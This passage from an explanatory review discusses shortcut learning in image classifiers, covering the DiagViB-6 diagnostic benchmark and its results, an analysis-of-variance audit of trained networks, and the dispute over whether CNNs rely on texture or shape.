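| Draw 2 | 60% | 95% | 90% | 30% | 100% |

In the first draw, the mean is 375/5 = 75% and the minimum is 20%. The network fails badly when position is correlated with shape, though the mean alone would suggest it is fairly robust. In the second draw, the mean is again 75%, and the minimum is 30%, which occurs when scale is correlated with shape. Averaged over both draws, FAAvg is 75% and FAMin is 25%.

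FAMin takes the minimum within each draw before averaging, so a different companion can supply the low value each time. In this example, it is therefore lower than the 40% mean over the two draws for position, the worst companion on average. Random variation between runs also lowers it. FAMin is best read as an estimate of how badly a network does when the least favourable companion happens to go with the target.

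### Which rules fit the training images?

In ZGO, a rule that uses only hue and a rule that uses only shape both classify every training image correctly, as in the experiments with equally predictive features. The study therefore measures which of the two features a model prefers, rather than an error.

If hue is the target and shape the companion, the training set still consists of blue 2s, red 3s and green 4s, and only the names of the three labels differ. If a single network were tested on both tasks, its two scores could not add up to more than 100%, because its prediction for a red 2 can match the digit or the colour but not both. The suite trains a separate network for each task, so the sum can exceed 100% in practice. Even so, an architecture strongly biased towards shape over hue will tend to do well on one task and badly on the other, so nobody should expect high ZGO scores on all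 30 pairs.

Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, generated DiagViB-6 images in which hue was correlated with three digits, and trained an encoder to summarise each image in a few numbers without using the labels. On the ZGO data, the encoder encoded digit and hue in the same number, and the classifier relied almost entirely on that number. As exceptions to this correlation became more common, the encoder captured more of the other variation and the classifier used it.

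More images of the same combinations do not show the model which factor determines the label either. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 on grids of this type. They tested the ZGO pattern, with three values per factor and one combination for each value, and made the training sets up to four times larger. Accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones.

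The training images in the CGO and CHGO studies contain evidence against the simplest shortcut, which is to classify by hue alone. According to the table, red appears on both 2 and 3 in CGO-1, so a hue-only rule gets some of the red training images wrong. But a network can still use hue to narrow the options to the digits that had that colour in training, and use shape only to choose among them.

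This shortlist rule fits every training image in ZGO, in all three CGO studies and in CHGO, but it gets every unseen combination wrong because the correct digit is never on the list. In ZGO each list has one entry, so the rule is the hue shortcut. In CHGO the rule becomes "blue means 2, otherwise tell 3 from 4 by shape". A network that follows this rule labels a red 2 as a 3 or a 4, however many red and green 3s and 4s it has seen.

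Of these studies, CGO-3 contains the most evidence. Each digit receives one of two candidate extra colours, giving eight possible patterns. In two of them, including the one in the table, every colour appears on exactly two digits, so hue alone does not reliably identify any of the three classes. In the other six, one colour still appears on a single digit. The shortlist rule fits even the first two patterns, because a network that has seen only 3s and 4s in green has never had to recognise a green 2.

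The rule is also reasonable given the training data. If the colours in training were a fair sample of the world, a smudged green digit would be a 3 or a 4, and excluding the 2 would help. The validation images follow the training distribution, so the rule causes no errors on them either. Eulig and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which gives no advantage to a network that uses shape alone.

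Apart from ZSO, the FGO studies are the only ones whose training images rule out both the hue shortcut and the shortlist for every class. All three digits appear in every colour, so each shortlist contains all of them and the network has to use shape to get every image right. The hue rule is wrong on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, so its predictivity is 0.95, 0.90 or 0.80. A network that still follows hue in FGO has failed to learn something its training data contained, whereas one that follows hue in ZGO, or the shortlist in CGO-3, has failed only to generalise as its designers intended.

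### When can a network infer an unseen combination?

That extension is possible if the network represents digit and colour separately. Uselis and colleagues study the case in which the network represents an image as the sum of two vectors, one for its shape and one for its colour. They prove that a linear classifier can then get every unseen combination right if each shape and each colour appears in two training combinations, provided the vectors are sufficiently independent of one another.

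The CGO-3 row of the table shows why this can work. The representation of a green 2, which never occurs in training, equals

red 2 − red 3 + green 3

Subtracting the red 3 from the red 2 removes the colour and leaves the difference between the two digits. Adding the green 3 then gives a green 2. The red 2, red 3 and green 3 all occur in training.

No such calculation works for a red 2 in CHGO. The digit 2 and the colour blue never occur apart in training, so the training images don't determine how much of a blue 2's representation belongs to the digit and how much to the colour. Even a network that represents digit and colour separately must also learn from the 3s and 4s that colour is irrelevant to the label and apply this to the 2s, or start with some tendency to prefer shape. CHGO is therefore a harder test than one would expect from its five training combinations.

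Ordinary training does not force the parts to be separate. In experiments with three values and two combinations for each, the same coverage as an evenly spread CGO-3, Uselis and colleagues found nearly perfect accuracy on seen combinations. On unseen ones, accuracy at recognising MNIST digits dropped by about 78%, to below the one third expected from guessing. This suggests that the networks had partly learned to exclude the right answer, as the shortlist rule does. The team picked the version of each network that did best on the test images, so the choice of model did not cause the drop. Accuracy on some other factors in the same experiments dropped by only 3 to 17%.

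### Why data augmentation does not count as a solution

An engineer who suspects that hue is a shortcut could recolour the training images at random. This form of data augmentation (altering training images while keeping their labels) would remove the link between digit and colour even in ZGO. Eulig and colleagues acknowledge this but do not treat it as a solution, because they want to measure how well a model uses the generalisation opportunities already in the data, and augmentation adds new ones. A model trained on randomly recoloured images also learns to ignore colour, which it may need for another task or to interpret an unusual object.

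The 30 ordered pairs illustrate the second objection. Random recolouring helps when the target is shape and the companion is hue, but when the target is hue, it destroys the property that the network must predict. An engineer could switch the augmentation for each pair, but would then be supplying the knowledge of which factor matters. Augmentation remains a sensible choice for someone who has a single task and is sure that colour is irrelevant to it, since the objection concerns what the benchmark sets out to measure.

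A follow-up from the same group shows how much outside knowledge the ZGO case requires. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022) note that collecting the missing combinations can be costly because some are rare. They instead add a cheap artificial dataset, made with an extended DiagViB generator, in which all combinations of the factors occur equally often. The network uses this dataset to learn separate representations of shape, colour, texture, lightness and background. This can teach the network what shape is, but when colour and object type always go together in the original images, those images do not indicate which of the two their labels refer to. The researchers therefore also specify by hand that the object label should depend on shape.

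## What did networks do on DiagViB-6, and what does that show?

In 2021, Eulig and colleagues tested nine models on DiagViB-6. Five were standard convolutional networks that they trained from scratch: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2 and DenseNet-161. The sixth was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whose convolutional layers they froze so that only a new final layer could learn the task. The other three use methods that might reduce shortcut learning. Automatic Shortcut Removal (ASR) trains a "lens" network to alter each image so that a classifier gets it wrong, while keeping the image close to the original. The classifier then trains on the altered images, from which the lens should have erased the easiest cues. The last two, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a variant called Factor-VAE, compress each image into 12 numbers, in the hope that different numbers will represent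 different factors.

### From full correlation to a few exceptions

The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on each target factor, averaged over the five other factors the target can be paired with and over five draws of classes. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Target factor | No shortcut (ZSO) | Full correlation (ZGO) | One added combination (CGO-1) | Two added (CGO-2) | Three added (CGO-3) | 5% exceptions (FGO-5) | 20% exceptions (FGO-20) |
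|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hue | 100% | 74% | 83% | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Lightness | 99% | 57% | 71% | 76% | 86% | 93% | 98% |
| Scale | 99% | 33% | 47% | 59% | 62% | 93% | 95% |
| Shape | 100% | 41% | 51% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 99% |
| Texture | 62% | 2% | 8% | 17% | 19% | 39% | 54% |

Like ResNet-18, the other eight models did worst on texture when there was no shortcut. Wide ResNet scored highest on texture, at 86%. The two autoencoders scored 34%, no better than guessing, because their reconstructions lose fine detail.

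With full correlation, scores for some pairs fell to nearly zero, so the network was following the companion factor in those cases. These failures can't be seen in the averages. Hue averaged 74% but scored 0% with its least favourable companion, as did scale, shape and texture with theirs.

Adding combinations to the training set improved accuracy slowly. When ResNet-18 had to predict scale and hue was the companion, its accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 1% to 19%, 42% and 53% with one, two and three added combinations. A network that followed the shortlist rule, which only considers sizes that occurred with a given hue in training, would have stayed at zero, so ResNet-18 generalised to some extent. For other pairs, such as texture with hue or shape with position, it was still using the shortcut after three additions. Wide ResNet did best on shape at that point, averaging 82%, but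 it reached only 48% with the worst companion.

Rare exceptions had a much larger effect than added combinations. With hue as the companion, ResNet-18's accuracy on shape was 0% under full correlation and 98% when 5% of the training images broke the pattern. CGO-3 is harder because it tests combinations absent from training, while the exceptions provide about 2,200 counterexamples of the kinds that appear in the test. The number of images outside the pattern can't explain the difference alone. If the six combinations in CGO-3 are equally common, half of its training images lie outside the original pattern, yet ResNet-18 averaged 62% on scale there, compared with 93% with 5% exceptions.

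In the mixed study (CHGO), the networks transferred little from the two classes that varied to the one that did not. In CGO-2, which has the same number of training combinations, ResNet-18 gained 15 to 26 points over full correlation on every factor except position, which was already at 100%. In CHGO, its accuracy on the class that never varied changed by at most 2 points on every factor except lightness, where it rose 27 points with a standard deviation of 21 over the five draws. The other eight models showed the same pattern, with lightness gains of 15 to 32 points and similarly large spreads. The only other sizeable gain was 12 points for ASR on hue, with a standard deviation of 15.

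### When one factor displaces another

Under full correlation, the score for one ordering of a pair nearly determines the score for the other. Eulig and colleagues summarise this as

P(A, with B as companion) ≈ 1 − P(B, with A as companion)

where P is the accuracy on the factor named first. ResNet-18 predicted shape about as well as in the study without shortcuts when texture was the companion, but its accuracy on texture was close to zero when shape was the companion. Position displaced the other factors, and texture displaced none of them.

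If the symmetry were perfect, the average over all 30 ordered pairs would be exactly 50%. The published averages for the nine models lie between 48% and 52%, so a model can do better on some factors in this study only by doing worse on others. For example, ASR averaged 60% on shape and 51% on scale, compared with 41% and 33% for an ordinary ResNet-18, but only 27% on hue, compared with 74%. Even with 5% exceptions in the training data, ASR reached only 34% on hue, while ResNet-18 reached 100%. Eulig and colleagues attribute ASR's weak hue results to the term in its training objective that compares the altered image pixel by pixel with the original.

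They offer two explanations of how a network represents a correlated pair. One factor may dominate the representation while the network ignores the other, which would produce the symmetry. Or the representation may combine both factors, which then share its capacity, and the symmetry need not hold. They think lightness and position share capacity in this way. The scores support an exception to the symmetry for this pair, because ResNet-18 got at least 99% on position with lightness as the companion and at least 31% on lightness with position as the companion, a total of at least 130%.

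Much of the symmetry follows from the design, since the two tasks differ only in the names of their labels. The exception is harder to explain. Sharing could explain why a network retains both lightness and position, but not why networks trained on equivalent images would favour position so heavily in one task and less in the other.

The pretrained ResNet-50 often used hue to predict position, whereas the other networks mostly did the reverse. Under full correlation, its accuracy on position averaged 68%, against 100% for the same architecture trained from scratch, and was 18% with the worst companion factor. Its worst score on hue was 64% instead of 0%. Eulig and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains little explicit information about location, so pretraining made the network partly insensitive to it. Freezing the convolutional layers probably mattered too, since the network could not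 relearn what pretraining had discarded.

### How far the 2021 results reach

The order of the factors is specific to this dataset and these networks. Eulig and colleagues chose the classes by intuition, and the nine well-separated cells for position may be easier to tell apart than the five sizes or the five textures. The low texture scores are especially hard to interpret. The autoencoder cannot recognise texture even when there is no shortcut, so its 4% average under full correlation is not evidence of a preference between texture and the factor correlated with it.

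Every DiagViB-6 image shows a single digit on a grey background, so the suite does not include background shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it or a waterbird by the water. It correlates only two factors at a time. None of the nine models tested is a vision transformer, the architecture behind many image models since 2021. The paper asserts that people are largely immune to shortcuts when they judge basic properties such as shape or colour, but it reports no experiment with people.

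Eulig and colleagues concede that success on DiagViB-6 is not enough to show that a model will generalise on real images, though they describe the diagnosis as necessary. They did not test whether models that score better on the suite also do better on photographs. The pretrained ResNet-50 gives some reason to doubt that good vision requires every part of the suite. Its insensitivity to position counts against it on DiagViB-6, but a classifier of cows usually benefits from ignoring where the cow is in the picture.

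### Later studies that used the suite

Klein and colleagues also measured their classifier's accuracy as exceptions to the link between hue and digit became more common. It scored 100% on validation images that resembled the training set, whether exceptions made up 0%, 5% or 20% of the data. On shifted test images, its accuracy rose with the share of exceptions, in five training runs per level. The team had to leave out position because its widely separated cells do not suit an autoencoder designed for factors that vary continuously.

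Saranrittichai and colleagues tested their remedy, which adds training images from the DiagViB generator, on target datasets in which each object had a single colour. The added images showed silhouettes of objects instead of digits. The network had to predict both the object and its colour in the target images.

| Target dataset | Seen combinations, without extra data | Seen, with extra data | Unseen combinations, without extra data | Unseen, with extra data |
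|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal silhouettes | 95.2% | 56.3% | 0.8% | 32.6% |
| Recoloured fruit photographs | 100% | 95.5% | 2.9% | 40.7% |
| Clothing photographs | 92.7% | 32.7% | 1.8% | 17.0% |

The gains on unseen combinations are large, but on animals and clothing they came with a large drop in accuracy on familiar ones. The extra images alone were not enough. When the network stored everything in one shared representation instead of a separate one for each factor, its accuracy on unseen animal combinations stayed at 0.3%. The figures in the table come from a version that also prevented the target dataset from changing the separate representations.

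Other researchers have used DiagViB-6 to test anomaly detection, where a model sees only normal examples in training and must flag anything else. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, treated images of one digit as normal and all other digits as anomalies. They trained on two environments with different factor settings, then changed one to four factors in the test images. All six detection methods did worse as more factors changed. Penalizing differences between a model's representations of the two training environments made the methods more robust. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) describes a similar setup, with 4 as the normal digit and 9 as the novel one.

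Carvalho and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a sign of shortcuts. However, a detector trained to flag unusual images could also react to a colour or size simply because it is unfamiliar. Their test measures sensitivity to such changes. It does not show which of two predictive factors a network relies on, which is what makes the original studies informative. None of these four papers reran all 30 pairs on newer networks.

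### An audit by analysis of variance

DiagViB-6 controls what a network sees in training. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, starts from a network that someone has already trained and uses an image generator to find out which factors affect its errors. The method is analysis of variance, a standard statistical technique for experiments with several controlled variables. For each factor, it groups the test images by the factor's values and compares their losses:

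F = (variation between the groups' average losses) / (variation among images within a group)

Suppose two images with a plain background have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and two with a busy background have losses of 0.7 and 0.9. The mean squares in the numerator and denominator are 0.36 and 0.02, so F is 18. If the background made no difference, F would typically be close to 1.

The audit then uses a fixed rule to classify each factor. If the network does much worse on values that were rare or absent in training, the factor has a coverage gap, and the remedy is to add images with those values. If there is no such drop, but the factor should be irrelevant and has a statistically significant F, the factor is classified as a shortcut. The remedy is to generate pairs of images that differ only in that factor and penalise the network for representing them differently.

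This test can miss an ordinary shortcut. In the balanced test of cows and camels, the background rule has the same average loss on grass as on sand, so F does not reveal that the rule depends entirely on the background. Detecting that dependence requires analyzing background and animal together. Sarkar acknowledges that the audit measures each factor separately and that interactions may require a larger design.

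In the first experiment, Sarkar trained a network to recognise shapes in DSprites, using 30,000 images in which horizontal position always predicted the shape and only a few of the 40 orientations occurred. On balanced images, F was 45.9 for orientation, which the audit correctly classified as a coverage gap. For position, the planted shortcut, F was statistically significant but only 2.1. Scale had no planted fault, yet its F was higher, at 5.8. Under the paper's stated rule, scale would also count as a shortcut, but the paper does not list it as one. Small shapes may be harder to recognise, and F cannot distinguish difficulty from reliance on a spurious correlation.

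Adding images chosen by the audit raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, or to 75.1% with the penalty. Adding random images from the balanced dataset instead raised it to 82.4%, and a version of domain randomisation, which varies all the factors broadly, raised it to 85.1%. Sarkar treats these two as ideal reference points because they draw on the full balanced dataset. But anyone who can run the audit has a generator that controls the factors, so they could produce balanced images directly. The audit may help explain a failure, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer it for choosing new training data.

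Sarkar also tested whether the audit can expose a faulty generator by comparing two generators of coloured shapes, one of which changed an object's size whenever it changed the drawing style. With the faulty generator, F rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. Such a check would be useful for suites such as DiagViB-6, whose conclusions depend on factors that vary separately. However, the comparison also needed a correct generator, and F for shape fell by 4.1 although the fault did not directly involve shape.

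### Less sensitive to one factor, more to another

The remaining experiment used artificial scenes with three objects, and the network had to assign every pixel to one of four classes. All 500 training scenes had the same lighting, background complexity, camera angle and degree of occlusion (how much objects hide one another). Only the objects' material varied. Sarkar audited the network before and after adding 100 scenes and 200 pairs of images, with the penalty on differences within each pair.

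| Factor | F before | F after | Diagnosis in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 | Shortcut |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 | Shortcut |
| Occlusion | 5.9 | 2.6 | Coverage gap |
| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 | Shortcut |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 | None |
| Object material | 1.5 | 0.1 | None |

The diagnosis of background complexity as a shortcut is questionable. The network saw only one level of it in training, so its errors on busier scenes could equally come from a lack of training on such scenes. It may have learned to label any plain area as background, which would be a shortcut, but a high F fits either explanation.

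The correction made the network less sensitive to background and light direction, but F rose sharply for camera angle and light intensity. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the penalty frees capacity that the network then uses for other irrelevant cues. The segmentation score, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, still rose from 0.948 to 0.998. Adding the same kind of data without the penalty gave 0.9995, and randomly chosen scenes gave 1.000.

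Camera angle can reach an F of 134.5 without causing more errors than before, because F is a ratio. Dividing all four losses in the earlier example by 100 would still give an F of 18. In a network that gets almost every pixel right, a tiny but regular difference between camera angles can therefore produce a very large F. Sarkar also gives no F values for the network trained without the penalty, so the added scenes may have contributed to the rise. Tiny differences in loss are a harder explanation to apply to the DSprites experiment, where F for scale rose from 5.8 to 26.3 after the correction while the network still misclassified more than a fifth of the test images. Sensitivity transfer would also fit the results on UrbanCars, a dataset with more than one planted shortcut, where removing one shortcut can strengthen another.

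## Do image classifiers rely on texture rather than shape?

The best-known claim about shortcuts in networks trained on photographs is that they rely on texture, although texture was the weakest of the six factors in DiagViB-6. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) combine edges into parts and parts into the shape of a whole object. There was already reason to doubt this, because a modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network.

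### A cat with elephant skin

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the item, such as bottles standing side by side. The team used only source images that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

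They merged the images by style transfer, which uses the filters of a trained CNN. For the object photograph, the method records how strongly each filter responds at each position. For the texture image, it records only how strongly pairs of filters respond together across the whole picture, which discards the positions. An optimiser then changes the pixels of a new image in small steps until its filter responses are close to both records. The team made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations, 80 per category.

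Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the team translated ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the 16 categories. The shape bias is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. A network that gives the shape category for 200 images, the texture category for 600 and something else for the other 480 has a shape bias of 200/800, or 25%.

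People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 reached 81% after training on a version of ImageNet in which each picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so its architecture did not prevent it from relying on shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ordinary ImageNet classify objects by local texture instead of global shape. They suggested that this may be a shortcut, since a network doesn't need to learn much more if textures are enough for the task.

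Texture is a less obvious shortcut than the grass behind a cow. An object's texture is a good guide to its class in most photographs, since elephants have elephant skin and cats do not. On silhouettes and edge drawings, which lack that texture, the CNNs were much less accurate than people, although Geirhos and colleagues note that such images also look very different from the training photographs. They designed the cue-conflict images to avoid that problem, but a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so the shape bias measures a preference for shape over texture rather than an error rate.

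Researchers still use the score to measure how much a network relies on shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that started out blurred, faint and nearly colourless and became clearer, as human vision does from birth to adulthood. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%, which is within the human range. A milder version of the training raised it to 83% and lowered accuracy by about four points.

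### Flaws in the conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to how the experiment compares people with networks. First, style transfer covers the entire picture with texture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it, so a CNN that adds up evidence from all positions receives more evidence for the texture category. Second, the supposed texture also carries colour and pieces of shape, because a texture made from many bottles contains the outlines of bottles. Third, the icons people clicked on showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

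Experiments directly support the objection about the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on a version of the images with texture only inside the object. The networks' shape bias rose substantially, although neither the networks nor the shapes had changed. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as that from training on stylised images.

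Nobody has measured how much the icons mattered, but the experiment may also have overstated people's preference for shape because the textures were hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. People who can't recognise a texture will rarely choose its category, even if they would prefer it in a clearer image. Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

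### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which better images would not answer. They argue that a network can prefer a feature without relying on it at all. A network prefers whichever feature decides its answer when two features conflict. Its reliance on a feature is the accuracy it loses when that feature is missing from an otherwise normal image.

Suppose a network adds up points for each label and picks the label with the most. On the cat with elephant skin, texture adds three points to "elephant" and shape adds two to "cat". The network picks the texture label whenever the two conflict like this, so its shape bias is 0%. On a normal photograph of a cat, texture and shape together give "cat" five points, and the next best label gets one. If a filter removes the texture, "cat" still wins by two points to one. The network therefore does not rely on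 texture to classify this photograph, even though it always prefers texture when the two conflict.

To measure reliance on each feature, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and weakened one feature at a time. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale, and reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. For local shape they used a 6 × 6 grid, whose smaller pieces also break up parts of objects. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons.

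The table gives accuracy on altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent CNN, and CLIP is a vision-language model trained to match images with text.

| | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
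| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The architecture alone doesn't determine this reliance, since modern training more than doubled the performance that a ResNet-50 retained when local shape in the images was disrupted. The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of its training images. A ResNet-50 trained on satellite images was more sensitive to the loss of texture than one trained on everyday photographs, and training on medical images made it more sensitive to the loss of colour for several datasets.

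The gap between 80% and 28% exaggerates the difference between texture and local shape, because the two alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical setting of the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that neither alteration removes a feature completely.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet, so the team drew the same lines on unshuffled images as a control. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy when only the lines were present and 7% when the pieces were shuffled, so the lines alone account for up to half of its loss on shuffled images. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with only the lines and 35% with shuffled pieces. Networks trained with modern methods may also have an advantage on this test, since some of these methods cut or mask pieces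 of the training images.

The test photographs were also easy to classify. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and distinguishing 16 broad categories takes little detail. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell to an average of 62% of its original value when they reduced texture, and to 24% when they disrupted local shape. Texture thus matters more for fine distinctions than the 80% suggests. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes, with unsurprising exceptions such as zebras, corn and stone walls.

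### What the shape-bias ratio hides

Kim and colleagues agree that the cue-conflict test is unreliable, but they want to repair it with new images and a new score. One fault is that the existing score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures but no better at recognising shapes.

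Another fault is that the evaluation restricts the labels. If a network's top prediction is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", an evaluation that allows only "cat" and "dog" records "cat". When Kim and colleagues counted the networks' top predictions among all ImageNet labels, CNNs recognised an average of 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the old images, compared with 20% and 30% with restricted labels. These networks therefore recognised neither feature in most images, and the famous ratio is based on the minority where they recognised one. However, the restriction had little effect on the ratio for a standard ResNet-50, which was 19% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set.

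Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images and shows shape and texture separately. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. To make a shape image, the team isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, while CNNs ranked the correct label first for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

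The score uses the position r of the correct label in the network's ranking of all labels. For N shape images, the shape sensitivity is

shape sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ

and the texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. If the correct label comes first, second and hundredth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. The shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both, so it is still a ratio, but the two sensitivities show how well the network recognises each feature.

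A standard ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture, which implies almost no preference. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels scored 0.05 on shape and 0.72 on texture, as expected if the images separate the two features properly. Among ResNet-50s trained with different methods, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both features.

A network's shape bias can rise even as it gets worse at recognising shape. Adversarial training trains a network on images with small changes designed to mislead it. One of its strongest versions raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%. On the new images, the same network had a sensitivity of 0.43 to shape and 0.50 to texture, so it was worse than the standard network at recognising either.

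REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape and texture scores come from different classes, so a preference of 50% means that a network recognises hourglasses from their contours about as well as strawberries from their surface. With less distinctive classes, training methods intended to strengthen the use of shape no longer had statistically significant effects. More importantly, each image shows only one feature, so the benchmark measures whether a network can recognise an object from shape or texture alone. It does not measure which feature the network prefers when the two conflict, or whether it relies on one of them in a normal photograph. The invented network with the points could do well on both halves and still classify every conflicting image by texture.

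Kim and colleagues object that Burgert's suppression test doesn't fully account for fine texture and depends on ratios. They also compared the benchmarks on 32 ResNet-50s, most trained with methods that should strengthen reliance on shape. REFINED-BIAS showed a significant rise in shape preference for all four families of such methods. A preference score derived from Burgert's test did not, and for some families it pointed towards texture.

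This comparison is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the training methods had the intended effect, which is one of the things a benchmark should be used to test. Two of the families also contained only three networks each. The objection about ratios applies more to the cue-conflict score than to the suppression test, which reports a separate result for each feature. The objection about fine texture is more serious because the filter left about half of the texture in the images.

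### Two animals from the same pieces

Unlike these tests, Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams isolate the arrangement of an entire object. Each anagram is a pair of images made from the same 16 square patches, which can form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The team made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they combined two corrections, one that made the picture look more like the first animal and one that made the rearranged picture look more like the second. The benchmark has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal.

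The configural shape score is the share of image pairs in which a network recognises both animals. Guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. A rule that depends only on which patches are present scores zero, because it gives both images the same label. CNNs restricted to small patches scored between 1% and 6%, so the seams between neighbouring patches are not enough to identify both animals reliably.

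A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, or 12 of the 72 pairs. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.61%. SigLIP, a vision-language model with a similar architecture and ImageNet accuracy, scored 77.78%. The best models came close to the human result. A network can therefore be accurate on ImageNet while making little use of how an object's parts fit together.

Training on stylised images and adversarial training both greatly increased the shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap with abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified the hidden shape in 14% of the pictures, compared with 9% for a standard one. Their own most shape-biased network reached 36%, a clear improvement but far less impressive than its near-human shape bias.

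The anagrams are painted animals on a grey background, so a low score may partly reflect an unfamiliar style. SigLIP learned from a much wider range of images than ImageNet and probably saw more paintings. But Doshi and colleagues found that every layer of ResNet-50 represented two different animals made from the same patches more similarly than the same animal made from different patches, which style does not explain. In the vision-language model EVA-CLIP, this pattern reversed in the later layers.

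They also tested how DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, combines distant parts of an image. When they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its closest neighbours, the model's configural score dropped sharply. Blocking exchange with only the closest neighbours had almost no effect. Across all 86 networks, those with higher configural scores also tended to depend less on the background in a separate test (correlation 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias).

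### Where texture ends and local shape begins

Much of the dispute is about how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and they explicitly allow it to contain small shapes. They count many bottles side by side as a texture, though a single bottle is an object. Burgert and colleagues count the parts of an object as local shape and reserve "texture" for repeated patterns and fine surface detail. A network that recognises a bottle by its neck would therefore be using texture under the first definition and shape under the second.

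The shuffled grids give a rough idea of the size of the structures the network relies on. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and about 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy with the larger pieces and lost most of it with the smaller ones, though the grid lines caused part of that loss. It seems to depend on structures that fit inside a 75-pixel square but often not inside a 37-pixel one. These could be a dog's head or a car's wheel, depending on how much of the picture the object fills. They are much larger than the grain of fur but much smaller than most whole objects.

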